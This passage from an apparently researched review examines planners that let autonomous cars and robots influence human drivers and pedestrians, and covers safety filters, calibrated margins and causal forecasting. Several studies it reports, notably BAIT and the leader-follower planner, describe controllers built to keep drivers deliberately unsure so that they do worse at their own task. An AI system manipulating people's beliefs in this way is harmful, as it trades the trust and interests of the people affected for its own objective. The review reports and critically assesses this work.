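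The same simulated driver starts deferring again after a crash. A long-term planner could in principle exploit this, since only the collision penalty counts against doing so. In the test, the full planner had significantly fewer collisions than the leader-follower car over 100 encounters, but it slowed the driver more. The full planner's model allowed drivers to lead or follow, whereas the leader-follower car's model assumed they would always follow.

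Sagheb and colleagues then tested the framework with 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person had 180 encounters, meeting each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the leader-follower planner, one used the same planner with added noise, and one used an approximate solution to the full framework.

| | Full planner compared with the other two cars |
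|---|---|
| Driver's progress, both roads | Significantly less than with either (p < 0.001) |
| Collisions, intersection | Significantly fewer than with either (p < 0.001) |
| Collisions, highway | About the same as with the noisy car (p = 0.87) |
| "The car's response was predictable" | Less agreement than with the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) or the noisy one (p < 0.001) |
| "I changed my inputs" because of the car | More agreement than with either (p < 0.05) |

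Random noise evidently wasn't enough to keep participants unsure. They found the noisy car easier to predict than the full planner, and they learned to get around it. It can still be obvious that a car will give way even when its steering wobbles.

In the study, participants scored points for progress and the car earned reward for holding them back, so lasting influence meant that people kept doing worse at their own task. Sagheb and colleagues describe this as keeping people driving defensively. An ordinary car has no reason to slow a driver who isn't in its way, and people might resist a car less if it only occasionally needed a gap.

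The method is also limited to one person at a time. Each additional person adds another strategy and set of beliefs to infer, and Sagheb and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which simplifications would make the inference practical.

### Trading influence against trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), several of whom co-wrote the earlier papers, object in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that unpredictable cars lose people's trust. BAIT is a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. It can either keep the driver unsure of the car's intentions or make them clear.

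BAIT keeps a running estimate of φ, which here measures how far the driver expects the car to yield, from 0 (the driver expects it to insist) to 1 (the driver expects it to give way). The short-term strategy z is the weight the driver currently puts on progress and on avoiding a collision. A driver who thinks the car will give way puts more weight on progress.

To estimate both, BAIT uses a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses for φ, and for each of these 50 guesses for z. Guesses for z gain weight when they explain what the driver has just done. Guesses for φ gain weight in the same way, but also when they fit what the car's own movements should have taught the driver. That lesson is a running average,

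new yield belief = 0.75 × old yield belief + 0.25 × current evidence,

where the evidence comes from features such as the sideways gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. If the driver's yield belief is 0.8 and the car then merges so aggressively that the evidence is zero, the belief falls to 0.34 in three one-second steps. BAIT uses this evidence only when the car is ahead and within 25 metres of the driver.

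A planner then compares 100 candidate manoeuvres by the belief each would produce. Two costs express the rival aims:

- influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²
- trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H is the driver's uncertainty, in bits, about whether the car will yield, and φ is the probability the driver assigns to the car yielding. The costs are as follows.

| Driver's estimate that the car will yield | Uncertainty H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
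|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver thinks the car has about a one-in-three chance of yielding. It is almost as high when the driver is certain that the car will insist as when the driver is certain that it will yield, so the car benefits much more from keeping the driver unsure than from convincing the driver that it will insist. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is certain that the car will yield.

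Before considering either cost, the planner rules out manoeuvres that are too likely to cause a collision or fail at the task, which it defines as those whose average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds a threshold. Mun and colleagues call this a conditional value-at-risk constraint. If costs follow a bell curve, that sum equals the average cost in the worst 38% of cases, so the constraint does not focus on rare disasters.

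For each merge, the switching controller, BAIT-adapt, uses influence mode if it has completed fewer than 60% of its last five merges or if φ is above 0.7, and trust mode otherwise. These rules can produce a cycle. Trust mode works best by convincing the driver that the car will yield, but this raises φ above 0.7, so the car switches to influence mode and tries to unsettle the driver. People may find a car that breaks the expectations it has just created harder to tolerate than one that is always assertive.

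In simulation, 30 drivers each went through 20 merges with every controller. Drivers became more aggressive over time with the transparent, trust-only controller. They made 22% less progress with the influence-only controller than with the trust-only one, a reduction similar to that from an earlier leader-follower method that rewards doubt. With the switching controller, drivers made significantly more progress than with the influence-only controller but significantly less than with the trust-only one.

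### Thirty drivers and three controllers

Mun and colleagues then had 30 people drive in the same simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person completed 20 merges in a row against each of three controllers, with the order of the controllers balanced across participants. Afterwards they rated each car from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Transparent | Switching | Influence-only |
|---|---|---|---|
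| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers made more progress against the transparent car than against the switching one (p < 0.01), and their progress grew over the 20 merges. The switching car held them back about as well as the influence-only car did (no significant difference, p = 0.811). That doesn't prove the two are equally effective, and in simulation the switching car was clearly weaker.

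Switching reduced the harm to trust but left much of it in place. People trusted the switching car significantly more than the influence-only one (p = 0.0128, against a threshold of 0.0167), but its median trust rating was 3, below the middle of the scale, so a typical participant still leaned towards distrust. It made people as uneasy as the influence-only car did, and they found it harder to anticipate than the transparent car (a median of 4 against 6). Mun and colleagues accept that it sacrifices comfort to maintain influence.

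The study didn't include the earlier controllers that rely on unpredictability. Mun and colleagues used their own influence-only version instead because it had performed similarly to them in simulation, but people might still have judged them differently.

The study also doesn't validate the belief estimate independently. The drivers' true beliefs were unknown, so Mun and colleagues reconstructed them from the recorded driving and compared BAIT's estimates with the result. But the reconstruction used the same model as BAIT of how beliefs affect driving, and was tied to the same running average. Close agreement therefore shows that the filter works as designed, but not whether it tracks what drivers actually thought. Asking drivers before each merge whether they expected the car to yield would have tested that more directly.

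Mun and colleagues also installed the switching controller in a small electric vehicle and ran ten merges in front of a second one with a human driver. They report that the controller ran in real time and consistently got the driver to yield. This is evidence that the system works on real hardware, but because they tested no other controller for comparison, it does little to explain why the driver yielded.

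### Is it doubt or assertiveness?

Mun and colleagues conclude that a car's influence on a driver depends on how predictable the car is, not on whether the driver expects it to insist or yield. A car that is obviously going to insist should therefore do no better than one that is obviously going to yield. The game of chicken predicts the opposite, since a driver who is certain that the car will go should give way.

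The evidence is an ablation that changed the influence cost to reward a clear belief that the car would insist. Simulated drivers made total progress of 1,963 against this "transparent-assertive" car, 1,958 against the trust-only car and 1,534 against the influence-only car, so being transparent and assertive apparently gained the car nothing.

But the simulated drivers were programmed to respond this way. They became cautious when their uncertainty was above 0.75 and switched to aggressive driving when it stayed below 0.70 for six steps. If uncertainty is measured in bits, a driver who thinks the car has anywhere from a 21% to a 79% chance of yielding becomes cautious, while one who is 85% sure either that it will yield or that it won't becomes aggressive. Under this rule, any car that makes its intentions clear will provoke aggression, even if it clearly won't yield.

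The ablated car may not have been very assertive either. Its cost was w_e H² + w_d φ², with most of the weight on H. With the weights from the trust cost, this comes to about 0.93 when the driver is completely unsure, 0.10 when the driver is certain the car will yield, and zero when the driver is certain it will insist. If a driver already expects the car to yield, the car can change that belief only by first making the driver less sure, which raises the cost. With a planning horizon of only five steps, it may do better to confirm the belief and accept the cost of 0.10. Mun and colleagues report the drivers' progress for this version, but not the belief it produced.

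Earlier studies offer some support for their view. Sagheb and colleagues found that people driving in person learned to anticipate the leader-follower car and avoid it, even though it kept trying to slow them down. An assertive car can still lose its influence if people know where it will go and have room to drive around it. This explanation applies less well to a merge where the driver has to brake, speed up or crash.

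The study with 30 people couldn't test the claim because its transparent car was also the accommodating one. People who pushed past it may have been responding to its willingness to yield or to their certainty that it would. The drone study doesn't resolve this either. So far, the experiments with people show that controllers that keep them unsure can hold them back for longer than controllers that predictably give way, but they don't show that the uncertainty is necessary.

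### Whether people exploit cautious cars

The argument for keeping drivers unsure also depends on people taking advantage of cars that always give way. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments with cooperation games in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with software agents that always cooperated. Those games involved no physical danger, so they are only indirect evidence about traffic.

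In Zhang and colleagues' model of what might happen on the road, drivers gradually adopt whichever behaviour has worked better, and they give little weight to rare accidents because they have too little experience to estimate the risk. In the simulation, two vehicles meet on a narrow road with gravel beside it. One version uses the following values.

| Driver and car | Driver's reward | Accident risk |
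|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Driver aggressive, car cautious | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Driver cautious, car aggressive | 17.9 | 0.109% |
| Both aggressive | −69.2 | 0.147% |

If the cars are designed for the worst case and are always cautious, aggressive driving yields 96.8 instead of 65.5, so all drivers eventually become aggressive. The accident risk then rises from 0.078% to 0.109%, an increase of about 40%.

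The same numbers support unpredictability more strongly than the ablation does. Drivers stop benefiting from aggression once the cars insist in more than about 26% of encounters. If the cars insist in a random 27% and drivers respond by becoming cautious, the accident risk is about 0.086%, lower than when the cars always yield. The randomness matters because drivers would push in whenever they knew in advance that a car would yield.

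This result depends on the setting. In two of the four kinds of encounter that Zhang and colleagues consider, an aggressive driver meeting a cautious car is safer than a cautious driver meeting one, for instance because they settle who goes first more quickly. They model the drivers in all four with equations, and assume that drivers notice how often the cars insist and adjust accordingly.

Among the driving studies, the clearest sign of exploitation is that people made increasing progress against Mun and colleagues' transparent car. The best-known change on real roads comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says that passive cars disrupt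 traffic and that the change is necessary to expand the service in San Francisco. His account is evidence that a car can be too cautious, but he doesn't say that drivers were exploiting the cars.

Waymo also gives a different account of assertiveness from the one behind BAIT. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), the company's David Margines says "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", because the car does what people expect of other drivers. He says the change has made the cars safer, though SFist notes that it hadn't seen the data. If he is right, a deployed car can be both assertive and easy to anticipate, the combination that failed in Mun and colleagues' simulation.

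Not everyone has found the newer cars easier to anticipate. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo took him "off guard" when it began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) describes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Some of the surprise could be temporary, since people who had learned the old cars' habits may need time to learn the new ones.

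A more assertive car still gives way when it has to. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* reports an example from Margines in which another car swerved into the path of a Waymo that had the right of way, and the Waymo braked and sounded its horn. A driver who sees this often enough could learn that cutting in works. Testing this would require counts of how often drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars before and after the company made the cars more assertive, and the published accounts don't include any.

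## The case for influencing only when a safe fallback exists

The Waymo that braked for a swerving car avoided a crash by not insisting on its right of way. On the most cautious view of influence, a car's safety must not depend on another driver's cooperation, whether the car is planning a manoeuvre or responding to an emergency. It may edge towards a gap to encourage the driver behind to make room, but only while it can still stop or steer back if the driver doesn't.

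### Planning for the worst response

The strictest way to follow this rule is worst-case planning, which treats the other agent as an opponent trying to cause a collision. Engineers define a failure set, which contains the situations that must never occur, such as two cars touching. They then work backwards to find the safe set, which contains every situation from which the planner can stay out of the failure set whatever the opponent does. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the calculation as

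V(x) = min{ g(x), max over the car's actions of min over the opponent's actions of V(next x) }.

Here g(x) is the safety margin in situation x, which is negative in a collision. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car always makes its best move and the opponent always makes its most harmful one. The safe set contains the situations where V(x) is zero or more.

The main strength of this approach is that it requires few assumptions about people. A leader-follower car relies on the assumption that drivers very rarely refuse to yield, and it would take a great deal of data to establish that for every kind of driver. A worst-case planner doesn't need that data, because its guarantee covers distracted drivers, bullies and drivers who have spent months learning how the car behaves, as long as their vehicles obey the physical limits in the model.

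Planning for the worst case can make a car too cautious even at an ordinary crossing. In an illustrative case, an autonomous car needs 3 seconds to cross a lane, and a driver in that lane is 35 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second. If the driver holds that speed, the car clears the lane with 5 metres to spare. But the driver could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and reach the crossing point in about 2.5 seconds. A worst-case planner therefore waits, even if the driver has flashed the headlights to invite the car across. In steady traffic the car may never cross, which is another example of the frozen robot problem.

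### Overriding the planner at the last safe moment

A worst-case calculation doesn't have to choose every action. In shielding, an ordinary planner drives the car, and a safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out. Hu's filter uses the rule

action = the planner's choice if V(next x) ≥ δ, otherwise the fallback action,

where δ is a buffer. The planner can lead, probe or bluff until its next action would take the car outside the safe set, and the filter then takes over. A car moving at 4 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. With no buffer, the filter would let it roll until it was 2 metres from the lane it wants to cross.

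The rolling car may well get the driver to slow down, but a worst-case filter won't let it cross while the driver could speed up again and hit it. A belief-space filter is less restrictive because it rules out responses as evidence comes in. In Hu's simulated example, a car meets a person crossing the road who may be walking or riding a Segway. The filter allows for speeds of up to 2 metres per second from a walker and 8 from a rider. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against the higher speed. It also accounts for how the car's beliefs will change, so the car can plan on having more evidence before it has to decide.

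Hu compared this filter with one that considers only physical positions and movements, in 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures.

| Filter | Trials without a safety failure | Tasks completed within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical situation only | 77.7% | 37.6% |
| Physical situation and beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The 37.6% illustrates how guarding against everything can limit task completion. The 77.7% is more surprising, because an exact worst-case filter would never fail from a starting point inside its safe set. Both filters were neural networks trained to approximate the calculation, and some trials may have started where no action was safe. The comparison therefore shows that a learned worst-case filter can be both overly cautious and unsafe, but it is weaker evidence about an exact one. The physical situation has seven dimensions, which Hu gives as the practical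 limit for exact methods, so an exact comparison may have been possible. At least 5.5% of the belief-space trials must have counted as both completed and unsafe, so completion doesn't imply safety.

The opponent also learned to exploit the car's beliefs by moving ambiguously, so that the car couldn't tell which of the two kinds of person it was dealing with and had to keep guarding against both.

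### A game against a plausible person

The belief-space filter narrows the possible responses according to what the person seems to be like. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) also narrows them according to what the robot is about to do. Its method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), takes a middle course between trusting a prediction and ignoring it by letting the robot use its influence fully, but only while a safe backup action exists.

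SLIDE starts from a reach-avoid game, in which the robot has to reach a target without entering the failure set, and the person tries to prevent this. The value of a situation is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over the robot's actions of max over the person's actions of V(next x) } }.

The signs are the reverse of Hu's, so low values are good. The function g is positive in a collision, and l is zero or negative at the target. The inner minimum records that the robot has reached the target, and the outer maximum makes a collision on the way still count as failure. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach the target safely whatever the person does.

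In the standard game, the person can do anything physically possible. SLIDE uses a neural network to limit these options. The network receives the last second of both agents' movements, the positions and types of the objects they might want, and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It predicts several ways the person might behave over the next second, such as continuing towards a bottle or switching to a mug, and gives each a probability. Because the robot's plan is an input, the predictions can reflect how the person's goal might change in response to it.

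SLIDE drops behaviours whose probability is below a threshold ε. For each remaining behaviour, it takes the range from the lowest to the highest action that is likely enough according to the network. The person in the game may then choose any action in these ranges, including the most harmful one. In the crossing example, suppose the network predicts that the driver will either brake or hold speed once the car pulls out. In the worst allowed case, the driver holds speed and covers 30 metres in 3 seconds, and the car can go. If the network instead gives acceleration a 10% chance and ε is 5%, the car has to wait.

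The robot's predictions change with every observation, so SLIDE includes them in the state of the game. The state consists of 24 numbers for the physical situation and 15 for the robot's belief. The robot can then consider what happens if it reaches for a bottle, the person keeps coming and its belief shifts, and check that it would still have a safe fallback.

A game with 39 dimensions is far too large to solve exactly, so Pandya and colleagues use game-theoretic reinforcement learning. One network learns V, a second controls the robot, and a third plays the person as an adversary. The networks train together in simulation. Whenever the adversary picks an action outside the allowed ranges, the training program moves it back inside. Training took 61 hours, compared with about 5 for a worst-case version. To keep the predictions simple, the researchers based them throughout training on the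 robot heading for the nearest object. SLIDE sometimes learns to go for a different object, so the predicted response may be to a plan the robot isn't following.

SLIDE therefore relaxes the cautious rule. It doesn't require the person to cooperate, but it assumes that their next action will be one the network predicts as plausible. Pandya and colleagues call this assumption the inference hypothesis. V is also only approximate, so safety isn't proven even when the prediction is correct.

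### Two arms and four objects

Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE in a simulated shared workspace, where a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. Neither knows which object the other wants. The simulated person prefers a different type of object from the robot's. If the robot seems to be going for the same type, the person switches to whichever object the robot seems least likely to want. The robot succeeds if it reaches any object within 15 seconds.

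The table shows results from 1,000 random trials per method.

| Method | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with a forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE's clear advantage is speed. In one trial, the worst-case robot held its arm back until the person had moved away, while SLIDE reached for a bottle immediately and the person switched to a mug. The differences in collisions among the last three methods are small enough to be chance. The difference in timeouts is more informative, since 1.6% of the worst-case robot's trials ended in neither a collision nor success, compared with none of SLIDE's. SLIDE therefore had about 16 fewer timeouts but 5 more collisions,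 and whether that is better overall depends on how bad a collision would be.

The worst-case robot did much better here than the cautious filter in Hu's simulation, completing the task 97% of the time rather than freezing. The task was forgiving, since the robot could take any of four objects and its arm was stronger than the person's. The hand-tuned rule is a weak baseline because it sometimes required more force than the robot had. Pandya and colleagues expect a better version to perform much like the worst-case robot.

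Giving the network the robot's plan narrowed the predicted range of the person's actions, but mostly at times when the robot wasn't changing the person's mind. Averaged over the arm's two joints, the predicted range was about 8 units out of a possible 20, compared with 12.5 for the network that ignored the plan. Around the moments when the person switched objects, the range was 12.8 with the plan and 13.7 without it, so SLIDE was nearly as cautious as the other method while its influence was taking effect.

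### People who don't respond as predicted

Unlike the persuasive car's simulations, these tests included a person who never gave way. With this stubborn person, who never changed objects, SLIDE collided in 1.8% of trials and completed 98.1%, almost the same as before. In one example, it tried to move the person to another object and, when that didn't work, took a different object itself. A car at the end of its lane has only one fallback, which is to stop and wait, so the same stubbornness would delay it far longer.

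Collisions doubled to 3.8% when the person always went for the object the robot seemed to want, because this person often did the opposite of what the network had learned to expect. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case policy when predictions are poor. They don't report how the worst-case robot did against either person, so the tests can't show how much safety that switch would regain.

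Pandya developed this work into a doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025), which also covers safe controllers for people with several possible intentions. Its abstract reports that reasoning about influence can make interactions more efficient without making them less safe, but it mentions no trial of SLIDE with people. It limits the work to single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future research, so it remains open whether people would learn to exploit a robot that always keeps a safe fallback.

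The thesis also extends the approach to language models. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) describe a filter of this kind, which replaces a language model's risky actions with safe ones in simulated driving and online shopping. They object to the usual safeguard, in which the model refuses to act, because refusing isn't always safe. Similarly, a car that stops halfway across a lane may be in danger. A fallback has to be a manoeuvre that works from the car's current position, which sometimes means continuing.

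The closest evidence from people comes from an earlier study of a different controller. Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, had participants collect diamonds on a screen alongside a virtual robot, steering with their hands. They recruited 22 people and analysed data from 21. One robot always went for the nearest diamond, and a reactive one avoided the diamond the person seemed to want. A proactive robot tried not to disturb people who had made up their minds and tried to lead those who were hesitating.

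| | Nearest-diamond robot | Reactive robot | Proactive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the team | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Person's average hesitation | 0.95 s | 1.2 s | 0.87 s |
| Participants ranking it first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

Teams did best with the robot that ignored the person, probably because people could easily predict it and work around it. More people preferred the proactive robot, though slightly less than half ranked it first.

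Pandya, Wang and colleagues report 13 collisions in 37,800 time steps, which they give as 99.96% safety. Those time steps, each a tenth of a second long, make up 84 games, so there was about one collision for every six or seven games. Each participant played four games with each of the three robots, so the 84 games seem to cover only one robot. The games were played on a screen, where nobody could get hurt, and people may take more care around a real robot arm.

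### Calibrating the margin on data

If a safety method depends on predictions, its designers can measure how often the predictions fail and build in a margin for error. Conformal prediction is a way to set this margin without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. It uses the errors on a set of past cases to find a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them. This coverage guarantee extends to new cases if they come from the same source as the old ones.

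Hu uses a related calculation to certify the belief-space filter. The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated 10-second encounters, which supports a claim that it is safe in at least 97.34% of encounters. In 475 encounters, the person acted outside the range the filter guarded against, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure, compared with about 0.5% of the others. Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting situations in which the filter was likely to wrongly predict the person's actions. This raised the certified level to 99.21%, but the car has to use a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver in about 5% of situations.

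This guarantee applies to one simulated opponent with a fixed policy. Hu argues that real people should be less dangerous than an opponent trained to cause failures, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't change how people behave.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, calibrate the filter's margin directly. Their filter is a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may use up its remaining safety. With d as the distance to a person in metres, the remaining safety is

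h = d² − 1,

so it reaches zero at one metre. The filter requires that

rate of change of h + h ≥ λ,

where λ is the margin. Suppose a robot and a person are moving straight towards each other and λ is zero. At 3 metres, h is 8 and they may approach at up to 1.33 metres per second. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 0.42. Raising λ to 2 lowers the limit at 3 metres to 1 metre per second.

The robot needs the margin λ because it has to predict how the person will move. Conformal risk control sets λ by comparing the predicted left-hand side of the rule with its true value in simulated encounters. The loss is the amount by which the error exceeds λ, or zero if the error is smaller. The method picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss below a limit α, here 0.01, and gives more weight to later moments in an encounter. A small neural network then learns to estimate the right λ for each situation,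 so the margin can be larger around an unpredictable person and smaller elsewhere.

Gonzales and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated runs through crowds and 100 in which one person approached head-on.

| Filter | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
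| Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

With the fixed margin, as with worst-case planning, the robot rarely reached its destination. In crowds it also had more collisions than the adaptive version, perhaps because a robot that spends longer among moving people gives them more chances to walk into it.

The team acknowledges that the robot fell short of its target of 99% safety at each time step and attributes this to errors in the network that estimates λ. The formula may also be partly responsible, because the printed algorithm leaves out a second margin used in the proof. The proof adds this margin because an average cost below α doesn't by itself make large errors rare. The margin is at least α/γ, where γ is the permitted chance of failure, so for 99% safety γ is 0.01 and the margin is at least 1. Adding it would restrict the robot much more. At 1.5 metres, the highest permitted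 approach speed would fall from 0.42 to 0.08 metres per second even with λ at zero.

The guarantee also covers only one step, which lasts a tenth of a second. A head-on run has 80 steps, and if failures were independent, a robot that was 99% safe at each step would have only a 45% chance of finishing the run without a violation. Most violations don't lead to a collision, but readers can easily take "99% safe" to describe the whole run.

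The training data is a more serious limitation for influence, because Gonzales and colleagues trained their crowd model on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. The theory allows for forecasts that depend on the robot's actions, but this implementation doesn't use them. The model can treat the robot as another walker, but the recordings don't show how people behave around a robot that slows down, hesitates or pushes forward.

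### When the robot's margin changes the data

Even recordings with a robot present would go out of date once the robot changed its behaviour. A car that adopts a smaller margin passes closer to people, who then respond differently from the people in the recordings. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. Influence makes the shift worse because its purpose is to change what people do.

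Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose changing the car's behaviour in small steps. The car starts with a margin known to be large enough, such as 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path. It drives this way for a while and records how far pedestrians actually stray. Before it adopts a smaller margin, it adds an allowance for how much the new driving could change their behaviour:

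allowance = β × largest change in the car's controls.

Suppose 95% of pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres, the new plan changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, and β is 0.6. The next margin is then 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 metres. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The guarantee requires a known limit, β, on how strongly people react. This is reasonable for a pedestrian who drifts a little further from a faster car. But when a pedestrian is deciding whether to cross, a tiny difference in the car's speed may change whether they go or wait, and so change their position by several metres. A β large enough to cover that would require huge margins, and the car would be back to planning for nearly the worst case. Influence often works through this kind of decision, because the goal is to get the other agent to yield instead of going.

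All the guarantees for robots and cars described here concern physical harm. Failure means colliding, coming too close or, in Hu's example, leaving the road. In the published version of the SLIDE paper, Pandya and colleagues say that careless influence can compromise people's "physical safety"; they had written only "safety" in the earlier version. A driver frightened into braking by a car edging out counts as safe if the two vehicles stay far enough apart.

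## Whether the predicted reaction can be trusted

All the planners described so far act on a forecast of how somebody will react, but a wrong forecast is more harmful for some than for others. A car that blocks the lane because its model predicts the other driver will yield may crash. A car that first edges in can still back out, and a car with a safe fallback mostly loses time. Moving first therefore requires a more accurate response model than the other approaches do. Most response models are based on recordings of people driving around other people, which can make a planner's influence look much larger than it is.

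### Merges that people chose to make

Suppose half of all drivers are disposed to yield and make room with probability 0.9, while the rest make room with probability 0.2, whatever the merging car does. Merging then has no influence on any driver.

People choose when to merge using cues that the recordings lack, such as eye contact or a wave. Suppose they merge in 80% of cases when the other driver is inclined to yield, and in 10% of cases otherwise.

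| | Drivers disposed to yield | Other drivers | Drivers who make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded merges | 89% | 11% | 82% |
| Recorded waits | 18% | 82% | 33% |
| A planner that merges regardless | 50% | 50% | 55% |

A model trained on these recordings learns that 82% of drivers make room after a merge and 33% after a wait. Merging itself doesn't change the chance that a driver makes room. The 49-point difference arises entirely because people chose to merge in front of drivers who were already likely to do so. A planner that merges regardless of who is behind it meets the ordinary mix of drivers, and only 55% make room. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because 82% is already accurate for the merges people made.

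If a merge is worth 2 when the driver makes room and −5 when the driver doesn't, the planner calculates an expected gain of 0.76 but actually loses 1.15 on average. Giving up the gap, which is worth 0, would have been better. The planner also underestimates how uncertain the driver's response is, calculating an entropy of 0.68 bits when the true figure is 0.99.

Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, prove that their planners' losses grow at most in proportion to the error in predicting the other agent's intentions. This is reassuring only if somebody measures that error for the moves the planner will make. The model above has no error on recorded merges, but it could still mispredict reactions to moves that the recordings don't include.

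Probing reduces the problem. If the car edges in and the driver makes room, the model estimates an 88% chance that the same driver will do so again, while the true chance is 77%. The gap shrinks from 27 points to 11 because the planner now has its own evidence about the driver.

Hidden cues can also make influence look smaller than it is. If people mostly force their way in when their lane is about to end and the driver behind has already refused to make room, the recordings will show few drivers yielding to a merge.

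### Observing a plan and carrying it out

Tolstaya and colleagues trained a network on 18 years' worth of continuous driving for a task they called conditional behaviour prediction. They acknowledge that the network can't distinguish correlation from causation. In their example, two cars in parallel lanes slow down together because a traffic light has changed, but the network treats one car's braking as a cause of the other's.

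One suggestion is to first check whether a planned trajectory is likely under the model. This would catch a manoeuvre that nobody performs, but it wouldn't help in the merging example, where people merge in 45% of encounters.

Some planners have assumed that their own car caused the change in another car's behaviour. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) compares the other car's behaviour with a forecast that leaves out the planner's car, and attributes the whole difference to the planner's car. The paper calls this a useful approximation but acknowledges that a driver may brake because of somebody three cars ahead.

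Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that planners need an interventional forecast, P(response | do(plan)), instead of a conditional one, P(response | plan). The "do" notation, from the theory of causality, means that something makes the car follow the plan whatever the circumstances. The interventional forecast describes what other drivers would do in that case, while the conditional forecast describes what they do when a car is seen to follow the plan. In the merging example, the interventional figure is 55% and the conditional figure is 82%.

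Tang and colleagues focus on a different cause of the gap, advance knowledge. A person who accelerates through a junction often does so because the other car has already slowed down. If a network receives the whole planned path, it can predict the early slowing from the later acceleration. Its forecast then describes the other driver as if they knew the plan before the car carried it out.

They demonstrate this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. Whichever would arrive sooner has the right of way. The robot car plans to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan, the human may not yield, or may brake much later than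 forecast, and the cars can collide.

On these figures, the robot car isn't on course to reach the crossing point first until nearly a second has passed. By then, a human driver who has held a steady speed is roughly 7 to 9 metres from that point and would have to brake at around 4 metres per second squared to stop. The conditional forecast misses this because when a car accelerates this hard, the other driver has usually already begun to give way.

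Tang and colleagues then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, an established prediction network, using nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. They divided each six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of the other agent's motion over the first two seconds. They did this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The last four seconds of the plan come after the forecast period, so they should get no credit, but they got between 37% and 41%, depending on the measure of accuracy. When Tang and colleagues blocked the connection that let later parts of the plan affect the early forecast, that share fell to about zero.

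The average amounts were small, at most a few centimetres of position error, because most recorded traffic involves little interaction. But the usual scores can favour the faulty network. Compared with a network that received no plan, the faulty one improved a likelihood score by 13.4% and the repaired one by 4.8%, so the faulty one would have beaten the repaired one in a competition judged on likelihood. The two were about level on two measures of distance.

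Removing advance knowledge doesn't remove the effect of hidden cues. Distelzweig et al. and Mustafa et al. use SMART, which generates traffic step by step, so other vehicles can't respond to something the planner's car hasn't done yet. But once the car starts to merge, the network has the same evidence as in the recordings, where cars mostly merged in front of drivers who were going to make room. It can still forecast 82%, and it would pass the test that Tang et al. propose, which they describe as only a basic requirement.

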